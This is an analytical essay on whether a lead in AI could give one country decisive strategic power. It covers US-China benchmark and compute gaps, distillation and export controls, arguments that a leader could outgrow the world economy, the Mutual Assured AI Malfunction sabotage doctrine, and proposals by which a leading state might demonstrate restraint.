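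Aircraft carriers required money and reorganisation. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1942 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers better. Very few countries have used them effectively since. The Soviet Union, which matched the United States in missiles and submarines, did not commission a carrier for conventional jet fighters until about 1990.

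Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. Getting so many parts to work together takes experience that engineers cannot fully write down, so stolen blueprints are not enough. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to build an equivalent of the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service more than eleven years after the American F-22, despite cyber-espionage, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that it was as good.

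An AI model is in one respect much easier to copy than a fighter jet, because once a company has trained it, the model is a file. Whoever steals the file gets the model's abilities without having to understand how the company produced them. The thief still needs chips to run the model and engineers to improve it, so stolen models would help a rival catch up once but might not keep it level for long. Weapons that a leader designed with AI would be as hard to copy as other modern weapons.

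Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, puts less weight on which country develops a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but over decades the United States became the stronger economy because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in one industry after another. Ding's account is convincing for slow shifts in economic power, but it applies less well to a technology that might let its inventor disarm a rival within a few months.

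### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States and China build nearly all the most capable AI models, and by some measures their best models now perform almost equally well. Caixin Global reports a gap of 2.7 per cent in the Stanford index for 2026. In October a Bloomberg analyst found a gap of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. The best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1, and the best from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

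The gap is much larger on other tests. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares late-November scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

These percentages depend heavily on how the testers build their scales. Kimi scored 28 per cent below Claude on that index, but only 8 per cent below (337 against 368) on another index from the same company. Artificial Analysis also revised its main index in the autumn. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 60 for an older Chinese model, evidently on the previous version. The stronger Kimi model now scores far lower than that. Developers also prepare their models for well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training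 data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, measures how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese ones. Others compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries.

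*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first matched the open model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks, and The Decoder reported the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of similar abilities.

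| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder | Open-weight behind closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 behind closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind Claude, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

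Even a lag measured in months is less exact than it looks, because a country's best score rises only when a developer releases a better model. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi was therefore five months behind the first American model to beat it and eight months behind one that it narrowly beat. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

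The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of about 148 to 159 and reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the range covers roughly nine months of progress. Averages over many models are more reliable, and they suggest that Chinese models lag by several months.

The American lead in computing power is larger. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, as Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power to run, the United States could run five copies for every Chinese one. A benchmark would not show this difference, because it tests what a model can do, not how many copies a country can run.

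China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that extra electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory. Qian also doubts that China is winning back its researchers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

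The United States may not lead in putting AI to use. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through industry first, and China is probably ahead in this. More than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, and users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Certifying a new model can take more than a year in the American armed forces.

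Most of these figures are poor measures of adoption. A download does not show that anyone uses the model for work, and many industrial robots have little to do with recent AI. Ding reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article, finding that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Nobody has shown convincingly which country is ahead.

### What spreads a lead and what protects it

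Open-weight models spread abilities quickly, and developers cannot take the models back. They reach countries that could never have trained them, although running the largest ones takes a lot of expensive hardware. But companies may stop publishing models once models become dangerous. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities. A government would have far more reason to intervene if a model had an ability that could decide a war, so open release may stop when a lead matters most.

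Falling costs help followers as well. Suppose it costs 1 billion dollars to train a model of a certain quality this year, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, training a model of the same quality would cost about 12 million dollars. A leader can stay ahead only by continuing to improve or by controlling what its rivals need to catch up.

Followers can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies made much of their progress this way, though several deny it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation, and American developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if these defences work and chips stay scarce.

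A company can prevent distillation completely by not releasing a model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. If an American company used its best model privately for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released an equally good one three months later without any delay, the real gap would be nine months instead of three. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so nobody can work out the real gap from public releases. A company that keeps a model private gives up the sales that Christiano expected it to want, but it might do so if the model were more valuable for its own research.

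The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies partly avoided the restrictions by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. But the restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. The restrictions might therefore protect the American lead for a few years but make it harder to protect later.

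China also has export controls, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows each user, to its list of restricted technologies. Similar limits on AI models would do little to change the gap between China and the United States, but they could set other countries back a great deal. If Chinese companies published fewer models, those countries would lose their cheapest way of keeping up. Segal thinks that they may never catch up if advanced AI also requires enormous amounts of computing power and can improve itself. China and the United States would then share a wider lead over the rest of the world.

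### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first. When Qian asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Benchmarks cannot measure how much a lead in AI matters, because the same small gap in scores can have very different effects. Suppose one AI model completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent. On a task of 100 steps, where a single mistake ruins the result, the better model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the other only 5 per cent. But if a person checks every step and corrects the mistakes, both models finish the task and the difference hardly matters.

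The American lead is also divided among competing companies. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of the best Chinese one. Segal describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they quarrelled over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even while American forces were using its model. Before anyone could use such a lead to rule other countries, either the United States government would have to gain control of the companies' best models, or one company would have to become strong enough to overrule the government.

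An old forecast gives a rough test of the idea that an AI lead soon becomes permanent. In a pitch to investors that the press reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). At the end of 2026, the lag in public models was still a matter of months, no longer than in earlier years. The forecast could still come true, especially if AI takes over most AI research and the lead starts to widen by itself.

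## Could one country outgrow all the others without a war?

A country might dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that it produced almost all of the world's output. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. He calls the essay speculative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

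### Why a lead in output could widen

Ordinary growth does not change the relative size of economies. If one country produces 2 and another 1, and both grow at 2 per cent a year for 49 years, they end up with about 5.3 and 2.6, so the leader is still twice as big.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do all the mental and physical work people do. Today, a country can use extra output to build more machines but not to make more workers. With AGI it could do both, and the new workers would produce more output and do more research. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a similar loop in the past. Better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth in world output rose from about 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BC to 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per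 cent soon after 1900. In his account, the loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

Davidson illustrates growth of this kind with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate. With k = 0.01 and the same starting outputs of 2 and 1, the leader pulls away.

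| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The leader starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and the follower at 1 per cent. By year 49 the leader is growing at 100 per cent a year, while the follower has only just reached 2 per cent.

In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible because energy and materials are finite. Davidson argued in 2021 that such models may still be informative until the economy nears its physical limits. But those limits matter a great deal for dominance, because they let the follower catch up. The follower is on the same path as the leader, fifty years behind. If neither can produce more than 100, the leader reaches that limit in year 49 and the follower in year 99. Growth alone would then keep the leader ahead for several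 decades, after which the two would be equal.

### Half the world's output

The formula treats each country as if it did not trade, but Davidson accepts that the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries had the same technology and kept trading with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

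Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point, and he compares it with Britain. Between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would be eight to three, giving it about 73 per cent of world output. China now produces one unit for every four produced elsewhere, so the same rise would give it two thirds.

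Britain's rise shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share of world output, but Britain's share never came close to half. The rise took four centuries, during which British output grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world's. To make the same gain in twenty years, the United States would have to raise its output relative to the rest of the world by about 11 per cent every year.

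Most economic forecasts for AI do not predict that one country will outgrow all the others. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The highest estimate for the United States is 45 per cent over ten years, which would raise the American share of world output only from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent even if no other country gained anything. *The Global Transition* (2026), by Benzell and two other economists, simulates 17 regions through this century. In its "transformative" AI scenario, the United States produces 25.3 per cent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 per cent. But the estimates in the White House paper assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, and Benzell's model also keeps human workers in production. These forecasts are therefore good evidence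 against American dominance through the AI they describe, but little evidence about the AGI in Davidson's argument.

A group of countries could reach half much sooner. Davidson's rounded figures are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which add up to 50.5. The bloc would lose this narrow majority if Australia left.

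### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Davidson's second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover how to make those machines.

He thinks a leading country might accept the economic loss from ending trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also stop trading gradually, or use the threat of stopping to get a trade deal that kept it ahead. A fast-growing economy would recover quickly. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 48 years if output doubles every thirty years, as it has in recent history, but 19 months if it doubles every year.

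The weakest assumption is that a break in trade would hurt every country equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third of its previous level and the others' to two thirds. The leader's share falls to 43 per cent, and the others can now outgrow it. A country whose rivals control several essential machines would be taking a big risk.

### Copying

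Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, but other countries can copy them, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Copying can be hard to prevent even when rivals have no spies. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

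The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be worth most if companies used it abroad. An American system might show a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but the country would lose income and might lose the customers to China. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to accept being poorer for a while to gain a larger share of the world economy.

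Britain tried something similar during the industrial revolution by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and skilled workers left, until Parliament repealed the bans.

Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He suggests that a small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Alternatively, the United States and its allies might extend their restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, or China and its partners might do the same to them. He thinks an alliance is more likely than a small group to make this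 effort.

In 2026, the American government restricts chip sales to China, but the Council of Economic Advisers also describes a plan for global dominance through technology exports. These exports may well make other countries depend on American companies, but they would also put American AI to work in those countries' factories, which is how Davidson expects the technology to spread.

### Would secrecy be easier if AI did the research?

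Kokotajlo argued in an earlier essay that gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead. He thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help other countries keep up, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, the leader would make a century of progress at the old pace in the year engineers elsewhere took to copy one product. He also expects fewer leaks, because once AI does the research, no human employee would need to know the important secrets, and a foreign government couldn't plant a human spy in a team of AI systems. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

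Davidson replied that the followers would have AI as well. Copying starts with clues that the inventor did not have, so he saw no reason why AI would speed up copying less than invention. Kokotajlo answered that if progress was that fast, AI from six months earlier would be far weaker. Both could be right, depending on the size of the gap. If the follower's AI made copying 10 times as fast, copying the product would take about five weeks instead of a year. A leader moving at 100 times the normal speed would make ten years of progress in those five weeks. The follower would still be behind, but by much less than without AI.

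Technology also spreads through sales, which secrecy doesn't prevent. Davidson suspects that companies spread more technology by selling and publishing than they lose to spies and hackers, and a company with a six-month lead has a strong incentive to sell. Kokotajlo expects the leader to sell its second-best products and keep the best for itself. That is plausible if a single company works closely with its government, but less plausible if several companies are competing for the same customers.

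The two also disagree about how fast a country or company that leads in AI could build factories. This matters because the follower may catch up in AI before the leader has built very much. Davidson considers a single company that controls the best AI and owns 1 trillion dollars' worth of machines and buildings, when the world has about 400 trillion. If others take nine months to catch up, and the company's factories and robots can double every month, it ends up with 512 trillion. If they double once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it ends up with 1.7 trillion. He later decided that monthly doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the AI might improve enormously before rivals caught up, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

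### Who would be next?

The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If each new bloc is the smallest possible majority, only two people are left at the end. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

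Davidson suggests they might join anyway, either by taking the risk or by using AI to make a binding promise never to split. He puts more weight on two other possibilities: a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, or the bloc could be a single country whose government can stop any part from breaking away.

A government's power over its own territory is a good answer for one country, but not for an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States would make up almost exactly half of its bloc. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States would need only one small partner to outgrow the remaining allies. The allies would want a guarantee against this before they joined, but nobody could enforce it, which is the commitment problem again. Shared democratic values might reassure them, but would also make many Americans and Europeans reluctant to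 shut out poorer democracies.

### Will growth explode at all?

All this assumes that growth speeds up a great deal. Many economists doubt it, because production depends on what they call weak links. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each needing an hour of work. If machines take over nine of them, the same workers can make ten times as much, but no more until somebody speeds up or automates the tenth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

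*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how long this might take. It measures automation's contribution to American growth since 1950 and projects it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The figures are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over in which years.

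*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result. In its model, growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress in each field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields, output in the model heads towards infinity within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The two teams therefore disagree mostly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation may not be a good guide to that if AI can learn almost any job. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

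If growth stays at 2.5 per cent a year, a country five years ahead of an otherwise identical rival produces only 13 per cent more than the rival, whereas it would produce 32 times as much if output doubled every year. Slow growth would also give the rival decades to copy the leader.

A leader might pull away even without an explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates thousands of contests between a leading bloc and a follower. The follower catches up in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years, depending on how long the initial lead lasts and how quickly investment responds. Self-reinforcing AI progress is present in 96 per cent of these extreme cases. In nearly all the rest, the leader pulls ahead by investing its profits in more computing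 hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn from using it.

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma did not know how strongly a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead, so he drew the number at random from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. A value above zero makes the technology gap tend to widen by itself, and five eighths of the contests started with one. The simulations are more useful for showing that several mechanisms could produce dominance than for estimating how likely it is.

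### Resources in space

Davidson's second route is to seize resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than everyone else's put together.

It is less clear that this would *create* dominance. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to take only 60 per cent of the solar system, which would leave its share unchanged. Other countries would have good reason to hurry to claim their own shares if they saw the leader preparing to expand. The leader would need a large advantage from arriving first to raise its share from 60 per cent to 99, and Davidson does not claim to know whether there is one.

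The argument is stronger as an explanation of how an already dominant country could make its dominance permanent. In the earlier example, the follower caught up fifty years after the leader had reached the limits of technology. Suppose instead that the leader had 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. The follower could later learn everything the leader knew and still have only a ninth as much energy and material.

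Taking most of the solar system would be harder to describe as peaceful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the moon or other bodies in space, so doing so would probably breach it. The leader would also have to keep others away from what it had taken, perhaps by force.

### Producing most of the world's output is not governing it

A country's share of world output is a poor guide to how much of the world it rules. In 1900 Britain produced about 8 per cent of world output and ruled about a fifth of the world's land. The United States now produces a quarter and governs hardly anyone outside its borders. Sytsma warns that a country with a decisive economic advantage may still be unable to force others to obey.

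Nuclear weapons are one reason a country might outgrow all the others and still be unable to dominate them. The security analyst Sam Winter-Levy reminded Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate North Korea. Davidson conceded that he should have dealt with this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. That may be true, but the leader would still have to disarm nuclear states, though with more money and better technology for doing so.

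A leader that had outgrown everyone would also gain little by ruling them. In year 49 of the example, it produces 100 and the follower produces 2. The follower is twice as rich as it was at the start and still has its own courts, police and taxes. Conquering it would add at most 2 per cent to the leader's output, compared with 50 per cent at the start. Conquest would also be much easier to afford, because an occupation that cost 1 a year would take half of the leader's output in year 0 but only 1 per cent in year 49. By then, the leader's decision would depend much less on money than on whether it feared the follower or wanted to change how people there lived.

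## Would rivals act before the leader was out of reach?

In Davidson's example, the follower does nothing for 49 years while the leader grows from twice its size to fifty times its size. A government that saw this coming might not wait, since every year would leave it weaker. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had roughly two years' supply. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was several times larger than theirs and that they would probably lose a long war. But they expected that they would soon be unable to fight at all, so they attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Japan lost the war, and American forces occupied it for nearly seven years.

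Japan faced the commitment problem as the state that was falling behind. Unlike Japan, a state falling behind in AI might be able to disrupt the leader's project without fighting the leader's army.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep any country from monopolising advanced AI. They predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

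Rivals have a reason to stop the leader from building a superintelligence even if the leader has no bad intentions. If the project goes as planned and the leader keeps control, its rivals' survival will depend on its goodwill. If the leader loses control, the superintelligence may threaten everyone.

Rivals also have a reason to act quickly, because a lag of a few months matters much more once AI does the research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, designing the next generation of AI together.

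The paper describes a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and moves to hidden interference with the training of an AI model, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last resort, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They base the early steps on Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

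They think the threat is credible because a large AI project is easy to damage. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. Secrecy would also be difficult, because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and excluding them would send much of the talent abroad.

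The argument is partly a reply to a congressional commission that recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China could watch such a project from space and would act before it was finished.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A bid for an AI monopoly is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it consists of research, much of which looks like the work companies do to improve a chatbot. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in a 2025 essay. Satellite images can reveal the number of data centres but not improvements in algorithms.

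False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of the real bids but mistakes 10 per cent of the ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit an ordinary project about two times in three.

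It is also unclear what should count as a bid. AI can take over research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a company's ordinary work becomes a threat to other countries. A leader could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. If a rival sets its threshold for attacking low, it will end up attacking commercial products, but with a high threshold it may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

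The leader can also make sabotage harder. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of ruining a training run at one site, its chance of ruining three complete copies at separate sites is 73 per cent (0.9³). Running three copies triples the cost, and a fault hidden in software that all the sites share could still ruin every run. Burying the data centres would cost several hundred billion dollars, which is not far above what American investors now put into AI in a year. A government that believed the project would decide its country's future could find the money, but it would probably worry more about the years of delay.

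Secrecy also makes it harder for sabotage to deter the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But a leader that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault has no reason to stop and will start again. To deter the leader, the rival has to make it known that it is ready to attack, and then the leader may blame it for accidents as well. If the leader retaliates, a software fault could lead to a crisis between two nuclear powers.

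Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what each step of the ladder means, and by building data centres away from cities. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. These would help, but they depend on the co-operation of the state under suspicion. Under threat of sabotage, that state might admit inspectors, but it might equally hide the project better.

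Stealing the leader's models could achieve some of what sabotage would, at less risk. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company could stop a determined superpower from stealing its models without crippling its own research. A rival that can regularly copy the leader's best model has less reason to destroy it, at least while the rival has enough chips to run the copy.

### Promising not to trample

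The leader could instead try to remove its rivals' fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them even if it easily could. They define trampling as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

Foreign governments might act because they believe this kind of advantage is coming, even though it may be impossible. They may also make little distinction between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

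In the model, a rival can fight now and take a known loss, or wait and risk a larger one. Suppose the rival would lose 30 units in a preventive war and 100 if the leader trampled it. If war was certain to stop the leader, the rival would fight when it put its chance of being trampled above 30 per cent. A rival that was sure the United States would gain the advantage, and saw an even chance that it would abuse that advantage, would put the chance of being trampled at 50 per cent and attack. If the rival thought the United States had only an even chance of gaining the advantage, the chance of being trampled would fall to 25 per cent and the rival would wait. If war had only an even chance of stopping the leader, the rival would fight only when it put its chance of being trampled above 60 per cent.

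Modest reassurance can therefore prevent a war when rivals are unsure, as they probably would be. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and a study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

A rival that is certain the leading state will become dominant is much harder to reassure, for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it has overwhelming power. The second is the type shift problem. Political leaders change, and even the same leader may want different things once domination becomes easy.

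Diplomatic assurances and public vows would do little to reassure rivals or bind a dominant leader. Breaking a vow damages a country's reputation, but a dominant country needs little from others, and its voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Spending money to prove good intentions would not bind the leader either, and it would not show that the leader is peaceful. A leader that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does, so it would be willing to spend the same amount.

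Domestic law might restrain the leading state a little. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes, and require its consent before a first strike. These measures would make it harder for one reckless president to act, as long as Congress and the courts still had real power, but they would not stop a president whom Congress supported. The wording of a law could also leave gaps. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations of more than a week by members of the armed forces, so it might not cover an attack by machines that was over in a day.

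The United States could also require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. A model that reliably refused to help with conquest would still refuse after its owner became dominant. But developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and whoever holds the model can retrain it. A model that refused to design weapons might still invent a sensor or a material that soldiers could use. The restriction would also have to apply to every later model that the first one helped to build, and foreign governments would need to know that the United States had no secret model without it.

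Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Such a pledge could quickly become small relative to the American economy. A trillion dollars' worth of assets is about 3 per cent of annual American output, but it would be about 0.1 per cent if output doubled every year for five years. A dominant leader might also recapture the chips, although it would have to do so at the moment it attacked its victim.

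Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These would still restrain a dominant leader if they made up most of its arsenal and it could neither fool their sensors nor secretly build ordinary weapons. A missile that shuts down when it crosses a certain border is easier to trust than one that must detect who started a war.

A third possibility is a mechanism that would disable the leader's data centres if it struck first. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions could return almost automatically if Iran broke the terms. But no automatic penalty applied to the United States, which left the agreement in 2018. An adversary might also fake the signal that triggers the mechanism.

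Only measures that physically disable the leader would be very effective after it became dominant. None of these exists yet in the form required, and a country would have to give up much of its sovereignty to adopt one. Weaker measures, such as promises, could still be useful because they may need to hold only until rivals catch up.

### Race, stop or build it together

Aschenbrenner proposed a bargain of this kind in 2024. He wanted the United States and its allies to win the race, partly because a comfortable lead would give them time to make AI safe. Once their victory was certain, they would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a guarantee not to interfere with them, if they accepted controls on the technology. He hoped the offer would also prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But the guarantee would come from a state that was about to become dominant, and Patell and Guest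 find promises hardest to believe in that situation.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants democracies to lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, limit its adversaries' access to them and gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that joined. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he called for slowing development to improve safety. He also described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two positions are consistent because, in his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A larger lead would give them more time, but it would also give China more reason to interfere.

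Others think racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2025 that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, trying to build it first invites war and leaves too little time to make it safe. Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to share the worry about safety. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

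The two camps differ over what a country would gain by winning alone. Suppose the outcome is worth 8 to each of two countries if both stop, 3 to each if both race, and 0 to a country that stops while the other races. If winning alone is worth 6, each country should stop when it is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will too, and inspections could give it that confidence. If winning alone is worth 10, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a penalty for racing would change that. Aschenbrenner puts a high value on an American victory, while Katzke and Futerman put a low value on any victory because of what might happen during the race.

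Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt. Without verification or a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

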